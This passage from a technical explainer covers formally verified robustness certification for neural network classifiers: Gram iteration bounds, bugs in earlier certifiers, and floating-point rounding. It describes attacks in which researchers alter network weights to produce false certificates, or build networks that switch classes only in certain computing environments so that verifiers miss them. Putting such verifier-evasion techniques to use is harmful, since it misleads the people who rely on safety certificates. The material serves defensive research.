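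One error was in how that program calculated the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input. It used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose and measures the stretch. The estimate approaches the true factor from below, so stopping early gives a number too small for a sound certificate. With some starting vectors, the estimate may never get close. The true factor for the running example's head is 3, but starting from (1, −1) gives 1.73 at every step in exact arithmetic.

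The program also added a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which made its estimates much too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which left its predictions essentially unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 images, Tobler and colleagues found a change within that radius that altered the predicted class.

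Another bug made the program certify an image at any radius when all its logits were equal, even though the smallest change could alter the image's class.

The Dafny certifier replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the true factor from above. Its first bound is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the factor. It then multiplies the transpose of the matrix by the matrix, which squares the factor, and repeats. After *n* rounds, it computes the same kind of bound for the resulting matrix and takes its square root *n* times, which gives a tighter bound on the original factor. For the example head, the bounds are 3.46, 3.08 and 3.005 after zero, one and two rounds. The certifier rounds intermediate results to 16 decimal places to keep the fractions short, and adds the resulting error to the bound.

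Tobler and colleagues proved that whenever the certifier accepts a vector of logits at a radius, every image that produces those logits keeps its class throughout that radius. The proof covers both the code that computes the Lipschitz bounds and the final comparison. They assumed the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two standard facts about matrix norms without proving them in Dafny. The proof also assumes that the network has only fully connected layers with ReLUs and no biases, and that it computes with real numbers.

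| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Radius | Correct | Certified | Correct and certified | Time for the Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1,024 | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 1,664 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

After that one-off calculation, certifying an image takes about 8 milliseconds. The share of images that the verified program certifies is at most 0.3 percentage points below that of the unverified program on the same networks.

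### Rounding in the extractor

If a monitor checks each computed feature vector against a box, the proof needs no bound on the extractor's rounding error, because the head receives exactly the vector that the monitor checked. But a feature region calculated from a set of images contains the exact features of those images, and the computed features may fall slightly outside it. The verifier must then enlarge the region by the largest possible rounding error. In the example at radius 0.5, an error of up to 0.01 in each feature lowers the guaranteed margin over B from 1 to 0.98.

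Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate how far the features can move, but Murray found that this slack does not cover the rounding in any of the three networks in the table. For each network, a search found 30 pairs of images that contradict the verified certifier's certificates when the network runs in single precision. The two images in each pair were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart. At the usual radii, a search around the certified test images found no contradictions, so the practical risk for these networks appears small.

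Rounding error becomes much larger if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and adjusted the head's biases to cancel it. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In single precision, the large numbers leave rounding errors after they cancel. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the verified certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network put in another class. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for the clothing network and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network.

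The running example shows why the head is vulnerable to rounding error. If the extractor adds a million to both features, the biases of A and B must each fall by three million to keep the scores unchanged. Single-precision numbers are 1/16 apart near one million and 1/4 apart near three million. At radius 0.5 the exact margin over B is still at least 1, but *T* rises from 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.43, so the corrected check no longer issues the certificate.

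Murray's correction applies the same idea to the whole network. A Lipschitz constant for the rounded network would not work, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for real arithmetic and bounds the rounding separately. The error after each layer is at most the error before it, multiplied by slightly more than the layer's largest stretch, plus new rounding in proportion to the size of the layer's inputs. At the head, the bound on the features' error is multiplied by slightly more than the length of the weight difference, and the head's own rounding is added. The certificate then requires, for every rival,

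```
(computed margin)  −  (Lipschitz constant of the margin) × ε  −  E₁  −  E₂  >  0
```

*E*₁ bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at the original image. The Lipschitz constant then limits how much the exact margin can fall between that image and another within distance ε, and *E*₂ bounds the rounding error at the other image. A separate check ensures that no number becomes too large for the format.

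The bounds are loose, so Murray also offers a tighter version for use before deployment. This version also runs each image in double precision, measures how far the single-precision features differ, and uses the measured sizes of the features instead of worst-case estimates. The table shows the share of test images each method certifies. HIGGS is a physics dataset with two classes, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

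| Dataset | Real arithmetic | With rounding bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

CIFAR-10 loses by far the most because its image vectors are long relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the image vector, while the margin that the Lipschitz check requires grows with the radius. The length is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the 62 characters. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the network for the characters has the same architecture and loses only 1.16 points. In half precision, the method certifies nothing on any of the datasets.

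The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. It computes the CIFAR-10 stretch factors in 19.5 seconds because it runs Gram iteration in double precision and adds a bound on the rounding error.

Murray proved the theory of rounding in Rocq, a theorem prover, assuming some standard facts about matrix norms. Generative AI helped write the proofs, but Rocq checks them, so a reader mainly has to examine the definitions, assumptions and final statements. The certifier that produced the table is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which nobody has formally verified. Murray checked that its real-arithmetic part reproduces the results of the Dafny certifier, which has verified code but ignores rounding in the network.

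### The same network on different machines

Two machines that use the same number format can still compute different logits if they add the terms in a different order. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so then subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks that behave normally in some environments and switch classes in another. No verifier they knew of could detect this, because each one analyzed the ideal network instead of the program in its environment. Unlike the attack by Zombori and colleagues, theirs does not depend on errors in the solver, so exact proof checking would not stop it.

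The threshold *T* is valid for every order of additions because the dot-product bound is, but *T* depends on the number format. If a developer certifies a head in single precision and later deploys it in half precision, the developer has to compute the certificate again, because *u* becomes 8,192 times larger and rounding the weights may slightly change the head.
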